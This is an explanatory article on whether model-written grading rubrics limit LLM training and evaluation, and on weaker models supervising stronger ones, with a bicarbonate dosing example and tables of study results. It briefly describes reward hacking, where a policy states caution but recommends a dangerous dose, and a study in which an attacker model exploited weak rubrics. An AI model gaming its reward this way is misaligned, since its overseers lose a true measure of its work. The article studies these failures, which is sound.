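# How far a model-written grading rubric depends on the strength of its writer, and whether weaker models can supervise stronger ones

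## How a strong model's judgement becomes a rubric, and why its strength might set a limit

A rubric is a scoring guide that lists the criteria a good answer should meet, usually with a weight for each to show how much it matters. Teachers have long marked essays with rubrics, and developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now grade their models' answers in much the same way. They have little need for a rubric when a program can check the answer, as with arithmetic problems or code that has tests. Medical advice and research reports are harder to grade because there is no single correct text to compare them with, and an answer can be right in most respects but dangerous in one. A rubric replaces the question "how good is this?" with a series of smaller questions that have clearer answers.

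Experts can write rubrics, but their work is expensive. Clinicians wrote some 48,000 criteria for HealthBench, a standard test of 5,000 medical conversations, according to *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Training a model can take tens of thousands of prompts, each needing its own rubric, so developers increasingly have a strong language model write the rubrics and cheaper models apply them. This saves a great deal of expert labour, but the rubrics then have whatever gaps the model that wrote them has. How far do those gaps limit what a rubric can measure, or what a model can learn from it? And what can a developer do when no stronger model is available to write one?

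### Writer, judge and policy

Rubric-based grading involves three roles. The *writer* is the model or person that produces the rubric. The *judge* is the model that applies it to a response. The *policy* (a term from reinforcement learning) is the model in training, whose responses the judge grades. One model can fill more than one role, but it is useful to distinguish them because a failure in one looks different from a failure in another. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of the field, treats the rubric as the evaluation standard and the judge as the evaluator. A judge can also give each response a mark out of ten without a rubric, but then the standard is internal to the judge and nobody can read it.

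Gunjal and colleagues built a typical pipeline. They took about 20,000 medical prompts and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a rubric for each, giving it the question and a *reference answer*, a known good answer to guide it. They told it to write 7 to 20 items, each with a short title, a one-sentence description of exactly what to look for, and a weight. Every item also had to be self-contained, so that a reader without medical training could apply it. For example, a judge who knows nothing about kidney stones can check a response against one of the sample items in the instructions, "Identifies non-contrast helical CT scan as the most sensitive modality for ureteric stones."

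A strong model can write down what a good answer contains in a *distilled rubric*, which a model without that knowledge can use to grade answers. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, the blogger Cameron Wolfe lists as a known weakness of model judges that they struggle to evaluate responses to prompts they could not solve themselves. A distilled rubric is meant to avoid that weakness, since its writer has already solved the prompt.

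*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "rubric" only for criteria that are explicit, organised, separable from one another, and open to independent, reproducible checks. Many grading prompts don't meet this definition. Gunjal and colleagues also tried using the same fixed list for every medical question, with items such as "the response contains correct information without factual errors". Such an item is a criterion only in form, because the judge has to supply all the medical knowledge needed to apply it.

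The simplest use of a judge's score is evaluation. *KWBench* (2026), which tests whether models identify the real problem in a piece of professional work, has 15 criteria for each task. The judge is Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models. It receives the response and one criterion, and returns pass or fail. It isn't given the other 14, so doing well on one criterion cannot turn a failure on another into a pass. A developer can also generate several responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score.

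Training is the more demanding use. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, the judge gives each one a score, called the *reward*, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many rounds, the policy drifts towards whatever the judge scores highly.

In the medical dataset of Gunjal and colleagues, a rubric has 7.5 items on average, and their policy wrote 16 responses each time it was given a prompt. Checking every item separately therefore takes about 120 verdicts each time, and training may use the same prompt again. The writer produces each rubric only once, so it makes sense to spend more on the writer and less on the judge. Gunjal and colleagues did this by using GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper relative of the writer, as their judge. Their policy was the even smaller Qwen2.5-7B, an open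 model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about seven billion parameters.

### From verdicts to a score

Suppose a rubric for prompt $x$ has $k$ criteria, and criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$. Write $c_j(x,\hat{y}) = 1$ if response $\hat{y}$ satisfies that criterion and $0$ if it does not. The reward is then

$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

The score is the sum of the weights of the satisfied criteria divided by the sum of all the weights, so a response that satisfies every criterion scores 1. Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between a prompt with seven criteria and one with twenty.

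Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. In their other method, implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric at once and gives a single rating from 1 to 10, which they rescale to between 0 and 1. This avoids having to decide whether an item deserves a 4 or a 5, but it also gives the judge more discretion.

### The bicarbonate example

One of the published rubrics covers a medical dosing question. A 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis, which means his blood is dangerously acidic. His pH is 7.05 and his base deficit, a measure of how much alkali his blood lacks, is 40 mEq/L (milliequivalents per litre). How much sodium bicarbonate should he receive in the first four hours?

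A standard formula multiplies base deficit by body weight by 0.3, which here gives a total deficit of 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq. Correcting all of it quickly can harm the patient, so doctors start with a partial correction, which the reference answer puts at about 150 mEq.

The rubric has six items with positive weights, which add up to 22. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example leaves out a seventh item, a "pitfall" with weight −1 for failing to mention the risks of overcorrection. The table shows the marks for a response that applies the formula correctly, uses all the patient's data, notes that the acidosis is severe and calls for care, and then recommends the full 780 mEq. It compares the response's marks on the published rubric with those on a rubric that a less knowledgeable writer might have written, one who knows the formula but doesn't know that doctors begin with a partial correction.

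| Criterion | Weight | Marks on the published rubric | Marks on the less knowledgeable writer's rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies and applies the formula | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | 0 | item absent |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | 0 | item absent |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the adjusted dose | 3 | 0 | 3 (without the clause on the adjusted dose) |
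| Reads the base deficit as severe acidosis needing caution | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Uses the patient's weight, pH and other values | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Score** | | **10/22 = 0.45** | **13/13 = 1.00** |

The exact published weights make little difference here. For training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced them with 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. With those weights, the response earns 2.0 out of 4.4, which is again 0.45.

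So the same dangerous answer gets less than half marks on one rubric and full marks on the other, even though the judge applies both correctly. A response that recommends 150 mEq, with the same working, also scores 13/13 on the thinner rubric, so that rubric gives a safe dose and an unsafe one the same score.

A gap like this does less harm than a mistaken item. A writer who believes that 780 mEq is the right dose might well add an item rewarding it, with a weight of 5. The dangerous response would then score 18/18 and the safe one 13/18, or 0.72. Training on that rubric would push the policy towards the wrong dose, whereas training on the thin rubric would not favour either dose.

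The figure of 150 can't be derived from the question, though. The formula gives 780, and how far below that to go is a matter of clinical practice. GPT-4o may have been able to supply the figure itself, but it did not need to, because the reference answer contained it. Some of a writer's apparent strength may therefore come from its sources.

### The argument for a ceiling

The example suggests a general argument that a rubric cannot carry a policy beyond its writer. It has three premises.

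1. **The writer premise.** A rubric holds only what its writer knows and thinks to include.
2. **The judge premise.** A judge that applies the rubric adds nothing to it.
3. **The policy premise.** A policy trained on the rubric learns only what the rubric rewards.

If all three premises hold, the policy can learn from training only what the writer already knew. It could still end up more capable than the writer if it started out more capable. The first two premises are enough to limit evaluation. Once every model under test meets all the criteria the writer could think of, the scores bunch at the top and can no longer be used to distinguish the models.

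Each premise sounds close to obvious, and each could be false.

The premise about the writer treats its knowledge and what it includes in a rubric as the same thing. A writer may have learned that rapid correction is dangerous but leave it out because it did not predict that a policy would make that mistake. Showing the writer actual responses might fix this without giving it any more knowledge of the subject. *The Rules of the Game* describes several methods that do something similar. In some, the writer compares a better response with a worse one and turns the difference into criteria. In others, it revises the rubric during training as the policy's behaviour changes. Reference answers go further, since they can give the writer facts it lacked. The limit then depends on whoever supplied the answer instead of the writer, which would still help a developer who has reliable answers but only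 a modestly capable writer.

A writer would refute the argument more cleanly if it produced, without outside help, correct criteria that its own answers fail to meet. People often know what to check in work they could not do themselves, and the same may be true of models. One could test this by keeping the prompts, judge and policy fixed and changing only the writer. If a weak writer's rubrics train a policy just as well as a strong writer's, that suggests the argument is wrong about where the ceiling is. But the two writers may have known the same relevant facts, so the result would bear on the premise only if the task required something the weak writer lacked.

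The judge premise is best seen as a design goal that some systems come close to meeting. *KWBench*, which has a single pass-or-fail criterion, comes about as close as any. But even there the judge has to decide whether a response addresses the substance of the criterion in other words, and it can run code to check a calculation against known figures, which gives it information the rubric did not contain. The premise looks weaker still with implicit aggregation, where the judge gives one overall rating. A judge that knows some medicine may well mark down a response for a dose of 780 mEq, even though no criterion in the thin bicarbonate rubric mentions it.

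A judge can also make grading less accurate by misreading a criterion or passing a response that only sounds as if it complies. An experimenter could test the premise by holding the rubric fixed and changing the judge. If stronger judges give more accurate verdicts from the same rubric, they are contributing either knowledge of their own or skill at reading. Gunjal and colleagues report that rubrics narrow the differences between large and small judges without removing them, which suggests that the premise holds only approximately, even for well-written rubrics.

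Reinforcement learning rewards the policy only for what the judge scores, but it may change other behaviour too. GRPO, the training algorithm that Gunjal and colleagues used, compares each response with the average for its group. If all 16 responses to the bicarbonate question score 13/13 on the thin rubric, none differs from the average, so the policy learns nothing about dosage from that prompt. But if the policy picked up some knowledge of partial correction in its original training, earning rewards for careful clinical reasoning on thousands of other questions might lead it to apply that knowledge here too. Such training would bring out what the policy already knew rather than teach it something new.

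The policy premise would fail if a policy improved on qualities that its rubric never mentioned, or if it outperformed the rubric's writer by some independent standard, such as an expert's grading or an answer key that the writer never saw. Researchers have studied the second possibility extensively outside the rubric literature, under the name weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a stronger model trained on a weaker model's supervision outperforms the weaker model. A policy may also learn to collect the reward without having the quality it is meant to measure, for instance by stating that caution is needed and then recommending the full dose. This is reward hacking, and it would make the writer's ceiling an optimistic estimate of what training achieves.

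### Two ways to have no stronger writer

The ceiling matters less the further it lies above the policy. When GPT-4o writes rubrics for a seven-billion-parameter model, the policy presumably has plenty of room to improve. The ceiling becomes a problem when the writer is no stronger than the policy, and developers reach that point in two quite different ways.

A developer may be unable to use the strongest available rubric writer, sometimes because of cost. *Baichuan-M2* (2025), a report on a Chinese medical model, acknowledges that larger models write better rubrics but rules them out as too expensive. Its developers wanted fresh rubrics throughout training, which removes much of the saving from writing each one only once, so they trained their own writer on the same architecture as the rest of their system. They report that its rubrics agreed with those of clinical experts 92.7% of the time.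 That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because GPT-4.1, which judged the agreement, counted two rubrics as consistent if they addressed the same dimension of quality, even if their wording differed. An item requiring 150 mEq and one requiring 780 mEq could therefore count as consistent because both concern dosage.

A small rubric writer does not always provide weak supervision, however. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), the writer and the judge both start from a four-billion-parameter Qwen model and supervise a seven-billion-parameter policy. But the policy belongs to an older generation of Qwen models, and the writer and judge first went through distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of another, usually larger, model. Distillation can bring a stronger model's knowledge into the rubric even if the stronger model writes none of it.

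The leading providers restrict both that route and the direct one. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers to use its models to build a competing product or service, "including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic expressly approves. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) prohibit using its models' output to develop competing models, and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* contain a similar ban. A rubric written by a model is also output, so a company that uses rubrics from one of these providers to train a rival chatbot would seem to be in breach, even if the chatbot is never shown any text from the provider's models.

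OpenAI's May 2025 agreement for businesses and developers lets customers use output to build models that mainly categorise, classify or organise data, as long as they do not distribute or sell those models. An in-house judge that returns pass or fail might qualify. It is much less clear whether a customer could then use that judge to train a competing model, and the agreement's definitions do not include "compete". Grading one's own product with a rubric written by a provider's model, without any training, looks safer under OpenAI's and Google's wording than under Anthropic's, which covers competing products as well as competing models.

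All three companies limit their services to supported countries and regions, so a developer elsewhere has no permitted access.

A company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to write its rubrics. It can use its previous model, the new model itself, human experts, or a mix. Chen and colleagues describe a growing line of work in which models generate and revise their own criteria as they train. If a writer's strength limits what its rubric can teach, this should add little, because the writer and the model being trained know the same things. But it could add a good deal if writing good criteria is easier than meeting them.

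The frontier developer also has more trouble telling which of these is true. A company that cannot afford the best writer for every prompt can still buy a hundred rubrics from it, or ask a specialist, and see what its own writer leaves out. The frontier developer has no stronger model to compare against, and in some subjects there may soon be few people who could make the comparison. A missing criterion like the one about partial correction would not show up in the scores. Researchers therefore study the problem indirectly, by having a weaker model supervise a stronger one and then using withheld correct answers or expert grades to see how much was lost.

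## Six rubric-writing models compared in medical training

In a 2025 side experiment, Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained the same policy several times and changed only the model that wrote the rubrics.

Six models wrote rubrics for about 4,000 HealthBench conversations, without reference answers. Another 1,000 conversations were held out for testing. In every training run, the policy was Qwen2.5-7B and the judge was GPT-4o-mini, which gave each response one overall mark out of ten. After training, each policy answered the 1,000 held-out conversations, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers against the physicians' criteria. The test did not use the writers' own rubrics, so a writer could not raise its policy's score by setting easy criteria.

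The table gives the results, followed by four comparison runs from the same study.

| What the reward was based on | Reference answer supplied? | Score on held-out HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Rubrics by GPT-4o | no | 34.2% |
| Rubrics by GPT-4o-mini | no | 32.7% |
| Rubrics by Qwen-72B | no | 32.7% |
| Rubrics by o3-mini | no | 32.4% |
| Rubrics by Qwen-7B | no | 31.9% |
| Rubrics by Qwen-32B | no | 31.1% |
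| Rubrics by o3-mini | yes, to the writer | 35.9% |
| Rubrics by physicians | not applicable | 34.8% |
| Judge's mark out of ten, no rubric | yes, to the judge | 31.7% |
| Judge's mark out of ten, no rubric | no | 23.9% |

Apart from GPT-4o's first place, the results give little support to Gunjal and colleagues' conclusion that larger or more capable models generally write more effective rubrics. Only 3.1 points separate the best writer from the worst. Qwen-7B beat Qwen-32B, and Qwen-72B, with ten times as many parameters as Qwen-7B, scored 0.8 points higher than the smaller model. They also credit reasoning ability, but o3-mini, the only one of the six writers that OpenAI built specifically for reasoning, finished behind GPT-4o-mini.

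The table has no error bars, but the paper hints at how much these figures can vary. A policy trained on o3-mini's reference-guided rubrics scores 35.9% in one table and 37.2% in another, for what looks like the same setup. For a rough comparison, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in the later paper *Rubricon*, trained a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on two sets of HealthBench rubrics and tested it on 500 held-out prompts, with three responses to each. The two versions differed by 3.15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.07 to 4.27, or about 1.1 points either way. That interval covers only the chance variation in which prompts are tested, and repeating the training would add more.

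By that standard, GPT-4o's lead over the weakest writers may well be real, but its 1.5-point lead over GPT-4o-mini is doubtful. The other five writers are within 1.6 points of each other, so their order means very little.

### What the reference answer added

Giving o3-mini the reference answers raised the score of the policy trained with its rubrics from 32.4% to 35.9%. This 3.5-point gain is larger than the gap between the best and worst writers, and it moved o3-mini, a middling writer, past GPT-4o. Clinicians have vetted an ideal answer for most HealthBench prompts, so a writer given that answer can produce a rubric without having to work out what a doctor would want.

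The physicians' own rubrics led to a score of 34.8%, 1.1 points below o3-mini's, although they should have had an advantage in a test that uses physicians' criteria. The difference is too small to show that o3-mini writes better rubrics than doctors, but it suggests that a model given a good answer can write them about as well.

The rubric also seems to be a good way of using the answer. The policy reached 31.7% when the judge compared each response directly with the reference. It reached 20.4%, the lowest score in the study's comparison, when it learned to imitate the expert answers. The paper overstates its results in calling even its weakest rubric method significantly better than direct comparison. The margin was 0.3 points, and Qwen-32B's rubrics scored below direct comparison.

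The rubric's content mattered about as much as its writer. Gunjal and colleagues compared several kinds of rubric, all written by o3-mini with reference answers supplied. Rubrics containing only the essential items gave 34.9%, and full ones gave 37.2%. Removing the labels that mark items as essential, important or optional raised the result to 38.8%. Removing the "pitfall" items, which describe likely mistakes, made no difference. The researchers suspect that models are poor at predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

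### A writer no stronger than the policy

Qwen-7B is the most informative of the six writers because it is about as capable as the policy. It is the same size and from the same family, with extra training to follow instructions. The policy trained with its rubrics scored 31.9%, eight points above the 23.9% scored by the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini marking responses without a rubric or a reference. Noise can't plausibly explain that gap. If rubrics could only pass on knowledge that the policy lacked, Qwen-7B's should have been nearly useless.

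GPT-4o-mini gave a much better training signal when it graded with a small model's checklist than when it graded unaided. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to rubrics being finer-grained and clearer. A judge asked for an overall mark may give most responses a 7 or an 8, which leaves the training algorithm few differences to learn from, whereas a checklist spreads the scores out. HealthBench also awards marks item by item, so any training that pushes a policy to cover more points should raise its score. Neither explanation requires the rubric writer to know more than the policy, and both fit the idea that training brought out knowledge the policy already had.

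GPT-4o-mini both rewarded the policies and graded the test, so a policy that learned what this model scores highly would raise both its reward and its test score. The study's main experiments reduce this concern a little. In those experiments, policies trained with rubrics outscored policies trained on rubric-free marks by up to 31%, in relative terms, on HealthBench and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with an answer key. A judge's scoring tendencies have very little influence on a multiple-choice score. But o3-mini wrote those science rubrics using reference answers, so the GPQA-Diamond result is no evidence about a writer as weak as Qwen-7B.

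Because the judge gave only an overall mark, it may also have supplied some medical knowledge that Qwen-7B lacked. That knowledge can't fully explain the result, since the same judge did badly without a rubric, but the experiment is not a case of a 7B model improving itself.

The experiment also doesn't test whether a weak writer limits how far a stronger policy can improve, because none of the six writers was clearly weaker than the policy it trained. The policies finished training with only about a third of the available marks, so they may never have come near the limit of any writer's knowledge. A harder test would use a half-billion-parameter writer, or train a policy as strong as GPT-4o on Qwen-7B's rubrics.

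### Do rubrics help small judges most?

Gunjal and colleagues also varied the judge, at first without training anything. For about 3,000 HealthBench prompts, they took the clinician-approved answer and had OpenAI's o3 make a worse version, for example by removing a safety warning or replacing specific advice with generalities. Judges of different sizes then scored both versions. Every judge scored the approved answer higher more often when it had a rubric, and the smaller judges improved most.

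Rubrics written with a reference answer did better here than rubrics written without one, but the comparison may be biased toward the former. The reference was probably the same clinician-approved answer that the judge was supposed to prefer. If so, the rubric would tend to list exactly the things that o3 had removed.

The second test used four judges to train policies on a different set of medical rubrics, so its scores are not comparable with those in the first table.

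| Judge during training | Policy's score with rubrics | Policy's score without rubrics | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% | 2.6 |
| Qwen-32B | 26.2% | 25.4% | 0.8 |
| Qwen-14B | 25.0% | 24.9% | 0.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 26.7% | 22.0% | 4.7 |

The smallest judge, Qwen-7B, gained the most from a rubric, and with one it trained a better policy than either the 14B or 32B judge. Scale AI concludes in its summary of the study that a small judge with a rubric can rival much larger ones. The training results support that for Qwen-7B, but they don't show that the benefit falls steadily as judge size increases. If rubrics compensated for smaller size, the 14B judge should have gained more than the 32B one, but it gained almost nothing. The paper also describes the scores as more tightly clustered with rubrics, but the range only narrows from 3.4 points to 2.9.

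Later work also found that a judge need not be large. *QUBRIC* (2026) kept the rubrics fixed and found that a 32-billion-parameter judge trained policies about as well as a 235-billion-parameter one or a leading proprietary model. In *EvoLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) tried five Qwen judges from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with a rubric writer trained alongside the policy. The larger judges were generally far better at picking the preferred response on a standard test (22% accuracy for the smallest and 68% for the largest). But the resulting policies averaged between 66.5% and 69.3%, with no trend by judge size.

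### Training runs from 2026

Few researchers have repeated the comparison of writers. Each new writer requires a new set of rubrics and another training run, and *QUBRIC* describes regenerating its data with a different model as prohibitively expensive. Some teams compare writers without training on each one's rubrics. Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, chose GPT-5.1 after comparing three strong writers' rubrics with human-revised ones on 200 tasks. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), replacing GPT-5 with a large open Qwen model lowered the score on a test of ranking responses by two points. Other training studies, including *Rubricon* and *RubricArmor* (2026), compare methods of writing rubrics.

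Two experiments come close to changing only the rubric writer. In the first, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, using rubrics written by either GPT-4.1 or Qwen3-8B itself. GPT-4.1's rubrics were better at identifying preferred responses, with 36.6% accuracy on one standard test against 26.2% for Qwen3-8B's. But the model trained with GPT-4.1's rubrics did no better, averaging 66.7% across twelve benchmarks against 67.5% with Qwen3-8B's.

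Qwen's small lead also means little, because it comes entirely from one coding test, HumanEval+, where the policy scored 73.7% with Qwen's rubrics and 58.7% with GPT-4.1's. Without that test, GPT-4.1 leads by 67.4% to 67.0%. When GPT-4.1 wrote its rubrics by the method of Gunjal and colleagues, the policy also averaged 67.5%. Most of the benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, reasoning or factual knowledge, where a rubric's finer judgements may matter less. On AlpacaEval, the only test of open-ended writing, the policies scored almost the same, with 45.5% for GPT-4.1's rubrics and 45.9% for Qwen's.

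The second experiment has repeated runs and a better measure of success. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to make items in a text-based crafting game. The model splits a job into parts and hands each part to a copy of itself. It first writes a short rubric, which it later uses to score the copy's work. The researchers had Kimi, a frontier model, write the rubrics instead, while the small model still did the scoring. A program checked whether the model had made the final item.

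Averaged over three runs, the policy succeeded 72.3% of the time with its own rubrics and 71.4% with Kimi's, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.4 points. On the second-hardest level, it succeeded 73.3% of the time with its own rubrics and 68.4% with Kimi's. Using one generic rubric for every part of every job lowered success to 67.8%, so the content of the rubric still mattered. Gunjal and colleagues likewise found that one generic list for all medical questions worked worse than specific rubrics.

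But the crafting game is an easy test for a weak rubric writer, because deciding whether a copy has made the right item takes little specialist knowledge, and the reward also included the program's assessment of the whole job. The small model had another advantage over Kimi as a writer: it was the model being trained, so its rubrics could improve along with its play.

In the medical experiment and both 2026 experiments, the weakest writer was about as capable as the policy. Replacing that writer with a much stronger one gained 2.3 points in medicine and lost a little under one point in each of the other two. Medicine is also where a writer is most likely to lack a fact the rubric needs. Three experiments are too few to establish the pattern, but it is what we would expect if a stronger writer helps mainly by knowing things a weaker one doesn't.

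Seeing the policy's responses can also help a rubric writer. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), an eight-billion-parameter writer that read them before choosing its criteria gave a better training signal than a 235-billion-parameter writer whose rubrics stayed fixed. The small writer was also trained to write rubrics, so the comparison cannot isolate the benefit of seeing the responses, but it does show that a developer can more than make up for a large difference in size.

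A rubric writer's strength may matter more when a model is looking for the rubric's weaknesses. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tested rubrics from eleven writers against the same attacking model on 45 difficult tasks. The attacker succeeded on 36% of the tasks when Claude Opus 5 wrote the rubrics and on 98% when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

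## Model-written rubrics against human-written ones

In Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiment, a policy trained with physicians' rubrics did no better than one trained with o3-mini's reference-guided rubrics. That comparison averaged results over a thousand conversations, and any sensible checklist might handle many of them. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model rubrics on cases chosen for their difficulty and found a very large difference.

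RubricBench, released in March 2026, has 1,147 prompts, each with two responses and a record of which one people preferred. The prompts come from existing preference datasets and cover chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety. The researchers kept only pairs that are hard to judge. Some prompts have unstated requirements, such as avoiding jargon when explaining blockchain to someone's grandparents. In other pairs, the worse response looks better because it is at least one and a half times as long, more neatly formatted or more confident in tone. The researchers also kept pairs on which judge models had reasoned badly.

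Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each prompt, and a senior reviewer merged the two, keeping only what both supported. Each merged rubric is a list of yes-or-no questions, usually four to six. The annotators worked from the instruction alone, so they could not write a criterion to target the flaw in the losing response.

Each model then judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the prompt, and with the human rubric. Random guessing would score 50%.

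| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric | Rubric gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |

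The *rubric gap* in the last column is the difference between a judge's accuracy with human rubrics and with model-written ones. (The paper lists 27.3 for GPT-OSS-120B, but the two accuracies it reports differ by 28.3.) The gap averages 26 points. Gemini-3-Pro has the smallest gap, but GPT-5.1 has a larger one than the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so stronger models do not reliably have smaller gaps.

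The first column is less reliable than the rest. Two judges score well below chance, which is possible because so many of the worse responses look better. When Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same benchmark with their own prompts in *Support Vector Rubrics*, GPT-4o-mini reached 56.1% without a rubric, 16 points higher than in the table. Across their five judges, accuracy averaged 57.4% without a rubric and 57.3% with self-written ones. The newer GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with its own rubrics (60.3%) than without any (61.1%). The survey by Chen and colleagues cites a case where naively generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, another test of judges, from 55.6% to 42.9%. So a model probably doesn't gain much by writing itself a rubric on the spot. The gap remained, though, since GPT-OSS-120B still rose from 59.0% to 83.1% when Sun and colleagues gave it the human rubrics.

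Rubrics written by Gemini led to worse judgments than human ones even when people applied them. Zhang and colleagues had two people judge 100 of the pairs, and these graders were right 92% of the time with human rubrics and 61% with Gemini's. Gemini as the judge scored 83% with the human rubrics and 54% with its own. Switching to Gemini's rubrics therefore lowered the human graders' accuracy by 31 points, whereas replacing those graders with Gemini and keeping the human rubrics lowered it by 9. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) describes a similar imbalance on a small set of 72 reports. Depending on the rubric, a judge passed between about 4% and about 96% of the correct reports, and replacing the judge model usually changed the figure by only a few points.

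### Counting omissions and extra criteria

To find out what was wrong with the model-written rubrics, Zhang and colleagues matched them item by item against the human ones. Suppose the human rubric has $M$ criteria and the model's has $K$. Let $H$ be the number of human criteria that at least one model criterion matches, and $U$ the number of model criteria that match no human criterion. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{H}{M}, \qquad \text{precision} = 1 - \frac{U}{K}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{recall} \times \text{precision}}{\text{recall} + \text{precision}}$$

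Recall falls when the writer leaves out criteria the annotators included, and precision falls when it adds criteria they didn't. Structural F1 combines the two and stays close to the lower one, so a writer can't score high just by listing every criterion it can think of. The researchers call $U/K$, the share of unmatched criteria, the "hallucination rate".

A Qwen model decides whether a model-written criterion matches a human-written one. The two match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same responses, so a vaguer version of the human criterion doesn't count. Human annotators agreed with the model's decisions on 79% of a sample of 200 criteria.

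In the bicarbonate example, the less knowledgeable writer's rubric contains three of the published rubric's six positive items unchanged. Its fourth item omits the clause on the adjusted dose, so the strict test would reject it. Recall is therefore 50% (3/6), precision is 75% (3/4), and F1 is 60%. That F1 is much higher than any method achieved on RubricBench, yet an answer with a dangerous dose gets full marks under this rubric. F1 weights all criteria equally, so it can be high even when the rubric lacks the most important one.

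The researchers scored five published recipes for prompting a model to write a rubric.

| Recipe | F1 | Recall | Unmatched criteria | Average number of criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RocketEval | 38.3 | 35.4% | 54.1% | 4.4 |
| CheckEval | 38.2 | 53.8% | 68.7% | 14.6 |
| OpenRubric | 31.5 | 47.5% | 72.6% | 15.4 |
| Auto-Rubric | 28.3 | 40.4% | 76.2% | 13.2 |
| TICK | 24.8 | 26.3% | 74.1% | 6.3 |

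The longest model-written rubrics had about three times as many items as the human ones but still missed around half of what the annotators thought essential. CheckEval, which starts from high-level criteria that people chose, had the best recall.

"Hallucination" is too harsh a word for the remaining, unmatched criteria, because the annotators deliberately kept their rubrics short and even a reasonable extra criterion counts as unmatched. When Zhang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how necessary each criterion was to the user's request, it gave the lowest rating, for irrelevant or invented requirements, to 17.9% of the model-written criteria and 10.1% of the human ones. The models' share is higher, but far below 70%. Their omissions look like a more serious problem than their irrelevant criteria.

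### How a rubric reverses a verdict

One RubricBench prompt asks for generic Java code that converts SQL queries to MongoDB queries and can "handle all the cases". MongoDB works quite differently from SQL databases, and no short program can handle every case. Response A gives a partial converter but claims that it covers everything. Response B explains that full coverage isn't feasible and offers code for a limited subset.

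The human rubric requires the response to acknowledge that "all cases" is unrealistic, define which queries it supports and which it excludes, and implement the logic for the supported ones. B wins easily on this rubric. The model-written rubric treats "all cases" as mandatory and requires a particular parsing library and programming pattern, neither of which the user mentioned. On that rubric, A passes and B fails for being incomplete. The model's rubric includes none of the human criteria, so its recall is zero. More harmfully, it penalises the honesty that the human rubric rewards.

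Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues describe what seems to be the same pair and note that B's conversion logic consists only of comments. That would make B a weaker answer than "functional code" suggests.

Still, the same pattern appears when another user asks "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric checks whether the response asks for the rate, while the model's rubric checks the arithmetic of a response that assumed 3%. The effect is strongest on safety prompts, where Gemini-3-Flash chose correctly 25.3% of the time with its own rubrics and 91.3% with human ones. If a user asks for something a model should refuse to write, every refusal will score badly on a checklist of what the user asked for.

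Gemini can probably recognize that some requests call for a refusal, so the instructions it received are a likelier cause. The published prompt for OpenRubric, the recipe whose results match the controlled table, describes the rubric writer as a specialist in instruction-following and tells it to break the request into testable constraints. The human annotators had broader guidelines, which included safety as a category. When Sun and colleagues had Gemini-3-Flash write its own rubrics in their setup, safety accuracy was about twice as high, at 50.0%, but overall accuracy rose only to 60.1%. Better instructions may therefore fix some of the worst reversals without narrowing the overall gap much.

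Using more computation on the rubrics didn't help either. Zhang and colleagues sampled up to 32 rubrics per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four rubrics to 46.8% with 32, while Gemini-3-Flash's stayed at around 57%. Sampling more rubrics doesn't help if the model consistently overlooks the same requirement. When the models revised their rubrics over several rounds, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy went from 46.7% to 45.7% and Gemini-3-Flash's from 58.0% to 58.2%. By contrast, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric, and 85.3% with eight.

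### Changing only the writer

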